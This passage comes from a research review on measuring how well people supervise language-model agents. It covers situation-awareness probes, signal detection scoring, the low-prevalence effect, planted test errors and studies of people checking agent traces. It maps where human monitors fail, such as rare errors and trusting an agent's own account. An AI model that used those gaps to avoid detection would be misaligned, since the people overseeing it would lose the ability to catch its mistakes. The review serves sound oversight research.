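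SPAM is based on a different idea of awareness. Durso and colleagues argued that a controller need not memorise an aircraft's call sign if they know where to find it. They also noted that controllers are sometimes surprisingly bad at SAGAT questions about information that would normally be on their screens. If those controllers still handle traffic well, they may be scoring poorly on SAGAT because they sensibly look information up instead of memorising it.

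### Objections to both probe methods

People must answer SAGAT's questions from memory, with the display hidden, and controllers in Durso and colleagues' study scored lower on it than on SPAM. But SAGAT doesn't appear to be mainly a memory test. If it were, people with better working memory should do better on it, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) found no support for that. Knowledge that matters to a person's goals may be easier to retain than a string of digits.

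Another complaint is that freezes interrupt the task. None of the 11 studies that tested this found that SAGAT harmed performance or raised workload, though many studies in this field are small enough to miss a modest effect. Awareness could also change even if performance doesn't. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that a probe can act as a cue, changing what people recall and what they think is relevant. For example, the fourth hotel probe mentions refunds, so the traveller may check the cancellation terms as soon as the display returns and catch an error they would otherwise have missed.

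SPAM has the same problem and probably makes it worse, because people can act on the hint at once. Its scores also correlate with workload, so a slow answer may mean that the person is busy rather than unaware. The ready signal should separate the two, but it lets people postpone questions until a quiet moment, so researchers mostly measure awareness when it is easiest to maintain. For someone supervising an agent, the quiet moments are the long waits for a tool to finish, and a study that measured awareness only then would miss the bursts of text in which errors appear.

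Endsley compared the methods in a review of 243 studies.

| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which the scores showed an expected difference | 94% | 64% |
| Studies in which the probes worsened performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
| Average correlation with performance, significant results only | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The top row reports sensitivity, which is whether a measure detects differences that theory predicts, such as experts knowing more than novices or one display informing people better than another. Other probes that researchers asked without freezing the task scored 73 per cent, between SPAM and SAGAT. SAGAT's 94 per cent comes only from studies that used it as intended, with real freezes and enough participants. Across all 152 SAGAT studies the figure was 85.5 per cent, still well above SPAM's.

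Endsley invented SAGAT, so the comparison is not neutral, although the primary studies come from many research groups. The review also gave a study full marks if at least one of its results was significant in the expected direction, however many were not, as Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. With ten independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold is about 40 per cent. Analysing SAGAT by level or by individual probe, as recommended, produces many tests per study, so some of its lead over SPAM may come from having more chances of a significant result.

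The correlations have a similar flaw, because the review averaged only the significant ones. When Bakdash and colleagues put back the non-significant results from 38 of the same papers, the overall correlation between awareness and performance fell from 0.46 to 0.29. The correction narrowed the gap between SAGAT and SPAM because it reduced SAGAT's figure more. SPAM's developers had defended it on other grounds, mainly that operators normally have their displays in front of them, so a test of awareness should let them use those displays.

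Moens and colleagues know of this criticism and still recommend SAGAT as current best practice. That seems right for tasks that can be paused, since no other tool has been tested as often. SPAM remains useful when a task can't be paused, or when researchers want to know how quickly people can find information on a display.

### Self-ratings

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor published in 1990, needs no task analysis and no freezes. In its short form, people rate three things after a task, commonly from 1 to 7: how much attention the situation demanded (D), how much attention they had to give (S, for supply), and how well they understood what was going on (U). The score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply:

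SART = U − (D − S)

The score is understanding − (demand − supply of attention), and it runs from −5 to 13 when each is rated on a seven-point scale. Ana, who thinks "Saver" is a discount, finds the task easy and might rate her understanding 6, the demand 2 and her supply of attention 5, which gives 6 − (2 − 5) = 9. A traveller who spots the rate and looks for the cancellation terms while the agent carries on might rate understanding 5, demand 6 and supply 5. That gives a score of 4, less than half of Ana's, even though this traveller found the error and Ana missed it.

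The example is invented, but according to Moens and colleagues, most studies that compared SART with probes found no significant correlation, while SART does correlate with workload and confidence. In one study, people answered probes and rated how sure they were of each answer. Higher SART scores went with more confidence but lower accuracy. Outcomes can also bias the ratings, because people who did well tend to conclude that they understood the situation. If an agent ends its run by reporting that a room is booked, its supervisor would presumably give a higher SART rating even if the agent had booked the wrong room.

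SART has people rate their "understanding", but they may not interpret the word as its designers intended. In a study by Durso and colleagues, controllers' ratings of understanding and of situation awareness correlated at 0.88, so the controllers apparently saw little difference between the two. Those who rated their understanding highest also left more work unfinished at the end of the session.

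Confidence is still worth measuring in its own right. A supervisor who knows they have lost track of an agent can pause it and read back through the trace, but one who is wrongly confident has no reason to. Asking for a confidence rating after each probe, rather than once after the task, lets researchers count how often supervisors were both sure and wrong.

### Eye movements and performance

With eye tracking, a camera continuously records where a supervisor looks and for how long, without the researcher having to ask them anything. The researcher then matches this record with what was on the screen. If the trace scrolls, the software has to link each glance to a line of text rather than a fixed position on the screen.

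If eye tracking shows that the traveller never looked at the word "Saver" or at the rate in the browser, they almost certainly did not read it. Eye tracking can't show that someone who did look understood what they saw, and Moens and colleagues conclude that it captures only Level 1. Even at that level, its results don't consistently agree with other measures. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or one of its variants, four found a significant correlation. The equipment also has to be calibrated for each person, needs steady lighting, and works less well for people who wear glasses.

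In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) had 13 people search a grid of rooms for victims in a computer game. They played three missions of up to 15 minutes each, and in two of them they could ask a language model for help. When they asked, the game revealed the victims' health for five seconds and the model suggested where to go. With this help, players rescued more victims per step but not significantly more in total, and their gaze shifted towards the chat window.

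Eye tracking showed that the advice competed with the map for attention, which the scores could not show. Oveisi and Manjunatha also report that novices relied passively on the model while experts kept checking its guidance against their surroundings, but that interpretation is less secure. Their "experts" were people who did well on tests of visual search and object tracking, not people with experience of rescue work. Players also had to look at the map to move, so a glance at it may have been a check on the advice or just navigation. Asking players whether the last suggestion was sound could have distinguished the two. In addition, the players were following a model's advice, not supervising an agent that acts for itself.

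Performance-based measures record what supervisors do rather than what they know. One version uses seeded errors, which are mistakes that researchers place in the work so that they know where to look for a response. This measures the outcome that matters most without interrupting anyone. But a supervisor may miss an error for reasons other than poor awareness, such as thinking it too small to bother with, and may catch one by luck. Treating performance as a measure of awareness would also bring back the circular reasoning that critics of the concept of awareness object to.

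Observer ratings, which are common in medicine, are of little use here. An expert can judge a surgical team's awareness from what its members say to one another, but a person reading a trace alone mostly sits still, which leaves the expert little to judge.

### Whether better awareness means better performance

The correlation of 0.29 in Bakdash and colleagues' critique came from papers that Endsley had already chosen. Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors then did a full systematic review, collecting 678 results from 77 papers. They found an average correlation of 0.26 between measured awareness and performance, which means that differences in measured awareness account for about 7 per cent of the differences in performance. Individual results varied so widely that a new one could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), an *Ergonomics*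 meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the association with performance as moderate and positive.

Knowledge may still matter even though the average link is weak. Unreliable tests lower any correlation, and the little evidence on SAGAT's reliability is mixed. One study of nursing students reported internal consistency between 0.37 and 0.72, while researchers usually hope for at least 0.7. Knowledge is also only one of the steps between seeing evidence and correcting an error. However, a display that raises awareness scores may not raise the number of errors people catch, so researchers can't substitute the scores for that count.

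Durso and colleagues tested directly whether air traffic controllers' awareness scores predicted how many errors they caught. Their 12 controllers first handled two sessions with seeded errors, such as a pilot who read back an instruction wrongly or failed to follow it. The controllers caught about half of the errors. The researchers then measured the same controllers' awareness with SAGAT, SPAM and SART in three other sessions.

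When controllers worked alone, no measure predicted anything. When they worked with an assistant, who was cooperating with the researchers and made some of the errors, SART again predicted nothing. Controllers who had answered more SAGAT questions about the present situation caught somewhat more errors, but the result fell short of the usual threshold for significance. The clearest predictor was how long controllers took to pick up SPAM's telephone. Those who took longer caught more errors, perhaps because they were reluctant to take their attention off the traffic. With 12 people and several comparisons, any of these results could be due to chance, but the last one suggests that people who respond quickly to a researcher's question are not always better at catching errors.

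In the same study, controllers who did better on SAGAT questions about the future left fewer tasks unfinished, while those who did better on questions about the present left more. Only a handful of people fell clearly into either group, but the pattern is another reason to measure the levels separately. A supervisor who studies every line of an agent's current step may get the highest Level 1 score in a study without knowing where the agent's plan is heading.

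### When the display is text that people can reread

Researchers developed SAGAT and SPAM mainly for displays that show only the present, such as an altimeter, which gives the current height but not earlier readings. A trace keeps its old text, so a supervisor can scroll back. Suppose a traveller cannot recall which rate the agent chose but could find the word "Saver" in the trace in five seconds. SAGAT would record that the traveller didn't know the rate, while SPAM would record a correct but rather slow answer.

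Which score is fairer depends on who raises the question. If the agent stops to ask whether the guest's name is spelled correctly, looking it up is as good as remembering it, and perhaps better. During live monitoring nobody asks, so the traveller will scroll back to check the rate only if they already suspect it is wrong. For catching errors live, a fact the traveller could look up therefore counts as known only if they have some reason to look and enough time to do so before it matters.

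SPAM's questions give supervisors a reason to look at the trace, so it will tend to overestimate what they would have known if left alone. A fast answer may show mainly that the text is easy to search. SAGAT underestimates what supervisors know, because they lose points for forgetting file names and prices that they didn't need to remember.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by matching the method to the probe. Hidden-display probes are most useful for testing whether supervisors understand what is happening and can predict what comes next, such as whether the booking meets the request and what the agent will do next, because a supervisor who lacks that understanding has nothing to prompt a search. Visible-display probes suit details. With SPAM, the software can also record whether the person scrolled, searched or opened a screenshot before answering, which separates what they remembered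 from what they looked up. If one group answers with the trace hidden and a similar group answers with it visible, the difference in accuracy shows roughly how much people could find but had not taken in.

People can look things up in seconds only when they know where to look. Rereading everything an average Claude Code prompt produces would take about ten minutes. At step 12 the traveller has about 80 seconds before the payment, so a fact that takes two minutes to find is effectively unknown. Response times from SPAM are more useful when researchers compare them with such a deadline as well as with one another.

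A visible trace can also lead a supervisor to a wrong answer. If the agent wrote that it had picked a rate "matching your requirements", the traveller may find that line and answer quickly and confidently that the room is refundable, even if it isn't. Durso and colleagues treated response time as SPAM's main measure, which was reasonable because their controllers had reliable displays and nearly always answered correctly, at least about the present. When the screen shows an agent's own account, a fast response is little evidence of what the supervisor knows unless the answer is correct.

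### Probes with autonomous vehicles and language-model agents

Researchers still use SAGAT with autonomous systems. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), 66 people supervised two simulated ground vehicles that drove themselves over rough terrain. Participants took over the driving when a vehicle got stuck and corrected it when it marked the wrong object as a target. In between, they counted people, bags and barrels in photographs, a task meant to distract them. Each person completed two trials, with a training review between them.

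The simulation paused five times in each trial. At each pause, participants answered three questions about each vehicle, one per level, so the maximum score was 30. The average rose from 22 in the first trial to 24 in the second, a borderline result, while task performance clearly improved. Before the second trial, some participants reviewed their first with a new replay tool that highlighted hazards and the vehicles' status, some watched a plain screen recording, and the rest heard a spoken description. Awareness did not differ significantly between these groups. According to the paper's abstract, however, the new tool produced the larger gain in awareness. That claim is based on participants who scored below average in the first trial, and even among them the difference was not significant.

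The study is a useful precedent because its participants, like an agent's supervisor, had to leave the system alone when it was doing well and step in when it was not. But it departed from the published procedure. Dallas and colleagues added the points from all three levels and all five pauses, so a reader can't tell whether people got better at seeing what the vehicles were doing or at predicting when the vehicles would need help. They asked six questions per pause, about half the recommended number. Without interruptions or stops, the second course took the vehicles only about nine minutes, so the pauses probably came closer together than the rules allow. Every group had a review, so practice could also explain the improvement.

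No published study appears to have used SAGAT or SPAM probes with people supervising language-model agents. The reviews that Moens and colleagues pooled cover pilots, drivers, nurses, submariners and robot operators, but the newest studies in those reviews date from 2024, when few people had used an agent that browses or writes code. Later work has used easier measures. In Long and colleagues' test of ParallelPilot, for example, developers rated their own awareness.

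The older methods may not work unchanged for supervising agents. Salmon and colleagues, in *Situation awareness measurement*, reviewed the existing techniques for military command and control and found that none was yet valid and reliable there, though they were widely used elsewhere. Researchers could test the methods on agent supervision fairly easily by showing one group of travellers the cancellation terms beside the rate and leaving them out for another group. If both groups score about the same on the Level 2 probes, either people are not reading the terms or the probes do not measure understanding. Eye tracking could help show which.

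## Scoring error detection when errors are rare

A study of live traces also needs to count the errors that supervisors catch, since awareness scores can't replace that count. Reporting the percentage of steps that a supervisor judged correctly is misleading when errors are rare. If an agent makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its steps, a supervisor who approves everything without reading it is right 99 per cent of the time.

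A supervisor who reads the trace can score lower than one who approves every step without looking. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 steps contain errors, and that the supervisor reading the trace catches 6 of them but also flags 99 of the 990 correct steps. That supervisor makes 103 wrong judgements and is right 89.7 per cent of the time, while the one who approves everything is right 99 per cent of the time.

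In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report two studies in which evaluators knew that a model was usually but not always right. They recommend testing whether oversight does better than deferring to the model. That test is a sensible minimum, but percent correct is a poor measure for it because it weights a needless pause and a lost hotel payment equally.

### Sensitivity and criterion

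Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two kinds of item apart from how readily they report one of them. For a supervisor, each step has one of four outcomes.

| | Supervisor flags the step | Supervisor lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Step contains an error | Hit | Miss |
| Step is correct | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of errors that the supervisor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that they flag. The theory assumes that every step arouses some degree of suspicion. Errors arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, so the supervisor has to choose a level of suspicion at which to raise an alarm. Two numbers describe the result:

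d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is how much more suspicion errors arouse, on average, than correct steps do. It is zero for someone who is guessing. The criterion, c, shows where the supervisor sets the threshold for raising an alarm. It is positive if they are reluctant to raise one and negative if they do so readily.

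The supervisor above has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is 1.53 and c is about 0.51. A second supervisor catches 33 per cent of errors and flags 2.5 per cent of correct steps. Their d′ is 1.52, so they can tell errors from correct steps almost as well as the first supervisor, but their c is 1.20, so they are more hesitant to flag a step. A clearer trace might help both of them, but the second could catch more errors straight away by being less hesitant.

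*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how accuracy can hide this difference. The researchers had five language models check restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The evidence of the violation was always visible, but the accompanying trace varied in how much detail it gave about the checks that the recommending model had supposedly made. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, accuracy fell from 80 per cent with no trace to 70 per cent with the most elaborate one. The overseers still caught nearly every error, and d′ changed little, from 2.42 to 2.68. But they flagged more correct recommendations as wrong, with false alarms rising from 39 to 60 per cent and c falling from −0.94 to −1.58. Chen and colleagues did not test people, who may react differently, but a study of people that reported only accuracy could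 mistake a similar shift for a reduced ability to tell correct work from errors.

Both measures are unreliable when a study has few errors. If a supervisor catches all four errors in a session, the hit rate is 1 and d′ is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, recommends adding half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, and adjusting false alarms the same way. Four hits out of four then become 4.5 out of 5, or 0.90, and three out of four become 0.70. Missing one error still lowers d′ by about 0.76, half the first supervisor's score. Researchers therefore need to combine results from many errors before they compare traces.

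### False alarms and the cost of a miss

A supervisor's alarms become less trustworthy as errors become rarer, even if d′ and c stay the same. The table shows this effect over 1,000 steps with a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10.

| Prevalence | Errors caught | Correct steps flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 40% |
| 1% | 6 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 6% |

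At 1 per cent prevalence, about 17 of every 18 alarms interrupt correct work. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the interruptions cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the formula for the best threshold:

β* = (share correct ÷ share with errors) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

The supervisor should flag a step when the evidence is at least β* times as likely if the step is an error as if it is correct. For simplicity, the following examples count only the costs and leave out the values. At 1 per cent prevalence, β* is 99 if a miss and a false alarm have equal costs. A supervisor with a d′ of 1.53 should then flag almost nothing, and would catch only about 1 per cent of errors. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, β* is 1, which puts the threshold midway between the two averages.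 The same supervisor would then catch 78 per cent of errors and flag 22 per cent of correct steps.

For the traveller, the second case is more realistic, because checking a rate takes seconds and losing the booking costs the price of a room. But the formula assumes the costs stay constant, and a person who has just investigated 17 false alarms may not look closely at the eighteenth.

### Deciding what counts as an error

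Researchers must decide which steps are wrong before they can count hits. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight, and count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors that people should detect. They argue that the task, the system and the person can each affect sensitivity and the tendency to report errors. They consider inaccuracy the straightforward case. To score the detection of unfairness, researchers must choose a standard of fairness.

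*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example that Langer and colleagues also use. A hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, so the women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's. If the provider has set a minimum ratio above 75 per cent, a supervisor who approves the list has missed an error. If the supervisor's employer thinks a difference of one person proves nothing, the same approval counts as a correct rejection.

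Agents create similar disputes. A user who asks an agent to tidy a folder may or may not want it to delete old drafts. Researchers can avoid most of these disputes by seeding only clear errors, such as booking a non-refundable rate when the user asked for a refundable one, but their results then apply only to clear errors.

The framework also covers only part of what oversight requires. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. That depends on the available interventions as well as on detection.

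*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a possible test in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. Such tests are expensive, may not apply to other settings, and may need repeating when the system or the staff change. A checklist is cheaper and can confirm that a stop button exists, but it may not show whether anyone would press it in time.

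### How rarity changes what people catch

Prevalence also changes people's behaviour. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people doing an artificial baggage-screening task missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

Later studies suggest that people miss rare targets mainly because they become reluctant to report them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where about half the displays contained a target with searches where 30 per cent or fewer did. When targets were rare, the criterion moved towards answering "no target" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals such as radiologists showed no reliable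 advantage over novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

Some of this reluctance to flag errors is rational, since the best threshold for flagging one rises as errors become rarer. But the reluctance does harm when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening and perhaps when an agent can spend money.

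The shift was larger in studies where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Users of agents seldom get feedback that quickly, so a study that provides it may overstate how many errors users would miss. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. A supervisor told to flag "risky" actions might therefore flag milder ones as dangerous ones become less common. If so, the false-alarm rate would rise even though the agent had improved.

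Overall prevalence can also hide how rare each type of error is. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players screened luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. An agent might make small formatting mistakes every day and delete the wrong folder once a year. Even with plenty of practice at catching errors, its supervisor would have almost no practice at catching the wrongful deletion, which is the most serious one.

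In most of this research, people searched still pictures one at a time. Paavola and Moore (2025) came closer to live monitoring in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*. People watched 8 to 20 discs that kept fading in and out, and had to notice when one stayed faint for too long. They did worse when these events were less common, but even then the events had a probability of 25 per cent, far above the error rate of a reliable agent.

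Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed the misses to lapses of attention. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* concludes that in moving displays people miss rare targets because they need more evidence before responding to them, not because they stop searching too soon. If an agent's supervisor misses errors because their mind wanders, an occasional task might help, but if they notice odd steps and dismiss them, they need to know how serious a miss would be.

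If a study seeds errors into half its tasks, the hit rate it measures will probably be higher than supervisors would achieve with an agent that is nearly always right. Its estimate of their sensitivity may carry over better if reading a trace resembles searching a picture. That resemblance is uncertain because reading takes longer and involves more judgement.

### Planted threats in airport screening

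Airports face the same measurement problem, since real weapons are too rare to show how well a screener detects them. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, a system that adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that a screener who detects the threat learns immediately that it was fake. The system also tracks each screener's performance, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

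Planted threats may also help screeners stay alert. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. Outsiders can't properly examine these findings because the performance data are classified.

In their first experiment testing the idea, Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls on a screen. Only one ordinary display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with known targets and feedback, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed very low.

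The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. In a later experiment, people looked for both a T and an O, and one letter appeared in 80 per cent of the planted displays. The hit rate for that letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent. The hit rate for the other letter went from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent, which was not a significant change. In another version, there was no benefit for a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had been seeing most often.

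Other attempts have had mixed results. In Paavola and Moore's study, asking some people to also report red flashes unrelated to the real targets did not help them catch more of the rare events. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

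Errors that researchers seed in traces to measure detection can also improve it. If they seed many wrong prices, supervisors will learn to check prices, and the study will overestimate how often people catch wrong prices in ordinary use. The study may also reveal little about whether supervisors would notice an agent that skipped half the search results. The seeded errors therefore need to resemble the agent's real errors in kind and number.

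A company could also monitor supervisors by planting errors in an agent's everyday work, but it would have to make the errors harmless. An X-ray system can remove a fictitious gun from the screen. Software would have to block an agent's fictitious payment even if the supervisor approved it, and the supervisor would then need to know that the real task was unaffected.

### Counting correct items in a continuous trace

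In most visual search experiments, each image is one item, so the number of correct items is known. A live trace has no natural unit. A 20-minute session with one step every ten seconds has 120 steps. If ten contain errors, and the supervisor catches six of them and raises 11 false alarms, the false-alarm rate still depends on how the researcher divides up the session.

| Unit | Correct units | False-alarm rate | d′ |
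|---|---|---|---|
| One step (10 seconds) | 110 | 10% | 1.53 |
| 5 seconds | 230 | 4.8% | 1.92 |
| 1 second | 1,190 | 0.9% | 2.61 |

The supervisor did the same thing in every row. A researcher who chose the unit after seeing the data could make almost any display look good.

One solution is to fix decision windows in advance. For example, the window for each step could open when the step appears and close 30 seconds later. Any flag that names the step in that time would count as a response to it. Supervisors should click on the step they mean, because windows can overlap and a flag at step 12 may be a late reaction to step 9. Short windows turn slow but correct responses into misses, so researchers should check whether their conclusions change with the window length.

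Researchers can also avoid the problem with free-response scoring, a method from radiology in which people mark as many suspicious places as they like. The researchers then report the share of errors found and the number of false alarms per hour or per task. The supervisor above found 60 per cent of the errors with 33 false alarms an hour. Nobody has to invent a number of correct items, and the result is easy to understand. However, these two figures don't separate sensitivity from criterion. If one display leads to both more hits and more false alarms than another, researchers need results at several levels of caution to tell whether it is better.

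### Finding the faulty step

A supervisor who says something is wrong with a task may not know which step caused it. Scoring detection by whole task can therefore make supervisors look much better at finding errors than they are.

Suppose a supervisor flags 60 per cent of faulty steps and 10 per cent of correct ones, and each judgement is independent. In a 20-step task with one error, the supervisor has a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least one step, so a study that scored whole tasks would report a hit rate of 95 per cent. But the supervisor would also flag at least one step in 88 per cent of 20-step tasks with no error, so d′ for whole tasks is only 0.44. The chance of flagging the faulty step itself is still 60 per cent.

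A flag can land on the right step by luck, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the overseer also gave the right reason. In 98 per cent of hits, it named the requirement that the recommendation had violated. Researchers could ask human supervisors for a short reason too, preferably after the run so that writing it doesn't interrupt their monitoring.

*Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) describes a similar task, in which participants marked biased words in news text and researchers compared their marks with those of experts. The paper reports both d′ and F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. Participants were better at leaving neutral words alone than at finding every biased one. Those with high d′ scores marked 50 to 60 per cent of the biased words with very few false alarms.

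F1 is attractive for traces because it doesn't require a count of correct steps, but it changes with how common errors are. A supervisor with a 60 per cent hit rate and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate has an F1 of 0.48 when 10 per cent of steps contain errors and 0.10 when 1 per cent do. Researchers therefore can't use F1 to compare studies with different error rates.

Errors also spread from one step to the next. The agent chooses the Saver rate at step 9, copies its price into a form at step 14 and reports the booking as refundable at step 21. It seems reasonable to locate the error at step 9 and to record a flag at step 14 as detecting the problem without finding its source. A supervisor who corrects only step 14 will change the form but keep the wrong rate.

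### Catching the error in time

During live monitoring, a correct flag also has to come in time. In the hotel booking, the traveller has 110 seconds between the wrong choice of rate and the payment. A traveller who notices the error after 100 seconds can still save the money if the stop button works at once. If the traveller notices after 120 seconds, the study should record it as after-the-fact detection.

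Researchers should set a deadline for each seeded error before the study begins and report the share of errors that supervisors catch in time. They should start timing when the first evidence of the error appears on the screen. The deadline should leave enough time for the agent to stop.

Average time to detection can mislead if it leaves out misses. Suppose one supervisor catches nine of ten errors in an average of 60 seconds, and another catches only the three most obvious ones in an average of 15 seconds. The second has the better average but misses seven errors. It is more informative to plot the share of errors that each supervisor has caught after 10 seconds, 20 seconds and so on, with the misses included in the total.

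When errors are rare, people may respond to them more slowly as well as miss more of them. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watched road scenes and responded to hazards after a warning sound. Their average response time was 0.28 seconds when every scene contained a hazard and 1.67 seconds when half did. The figures come from separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed. Still, a supervisor who expects an error in every task will probably react faster than someone using an agent at home, so a study with an error in every task could make deadlines look easier to meet than they are.

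### Whether supervisors know when they are wrong

Researchers can use confidence ratings, for judgements about steps as well as answers to probes, to measure calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. If a supervisor is 90 per cent sure about each of 50 steps but right about 35 (70 per cent), they are overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Calibration alone is misleading when errors are rare. If 1 per cent of steps are wrong, a supervisor who says they are 99 per cent sure that each step is correct is perfectly calibrated but can't identify a single error. Researchers should also compare supervisors' confidence when they missed errors with their confidence when they rightly approved correct steps.

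Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison for their language models' false alarms. Google's Gemma averaged 75.6 out of 100 in confidence when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91.3 when it correctly accepted one, so low confidence was a useful warning. Alibaba's Qwen3 averaged 94.4 and 94.9, which made its confidence almost useless for finding its mistakes. If human supervisors resemble Qwen3, asking them to look again whenever they feel unsure will catch few of the errors they missed.

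Researchers can also use confidence ratings to see what would happen if a supervisor were more cautious. They first count only the steps the supervisor was almost certain were wrong, then add those the supervisor thought were probably wrong, and so on, calculating the hit and false-alarm rates at each stage. If one display produces more hits than another at every false-alarm rate, it has helped people better tell errors from correct steps, whatever threshold they chose.

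Asking supervisors to rate every step would change the task, because it would make them examine steps they might otherwise have skipped. Researchers can instead ask them to rate a selection of steps after the run, but by then the supervisors may know how the task ended.

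## Experiments on checking an agent's finished work

If people miss errors when they check an agent's finished work at their own pace, live supervisors will probably miss at least as many. Two research groups have studied such checks in detail. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of the browsing agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 people. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people review code from a programming agent.

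### Errors that people missed in everyday tasks

The participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study worked for a large technology firm and were familiar with AI agents, but had never used Magentic-UI. Each ran three tasks at once, so they could watch some of the work live but had to catch up on the rest. The table shows how many attempts ended with a wrong result, meaning the agent made a mistake and the person did not correct it.

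| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order | 9 | 1 |
| Collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The aquarium task asked how much a family of two adults and two young children would save over four visits by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three people noticed, but none got the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, although residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be looking at the right moment.

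Some participants noticed a problem but didn't act on it. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, then added, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and was happy with five. Accepting five seems sensible, and a study that scored it as a missed error would understate what the participant knew.

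Eight of the 12 people let the final answer guide their checking. Four mainly reviewed the answer rather than the trace, and the other four looked further only if something in the answer seemed wrong. If a ticket price was only an estimate but the total looked plausible, they had no reason to look further.

### Three ways to summarise a trace

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of it. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes, with arrows showing their order. The citation summary was a short account of the answer and how the agent reached it, with phrases linked to screenshots. The specification was a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

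Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, tried all three designs. They imagined coming back to a finished task and said whether the answer was right, wrong or impossible to confirm from the information given. The full trace stayed available beside each summary. Each person judged two wrong answers and one right answer per design. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages, which fit 23 judgements of wrong answers per design rather than the expected 24.

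| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

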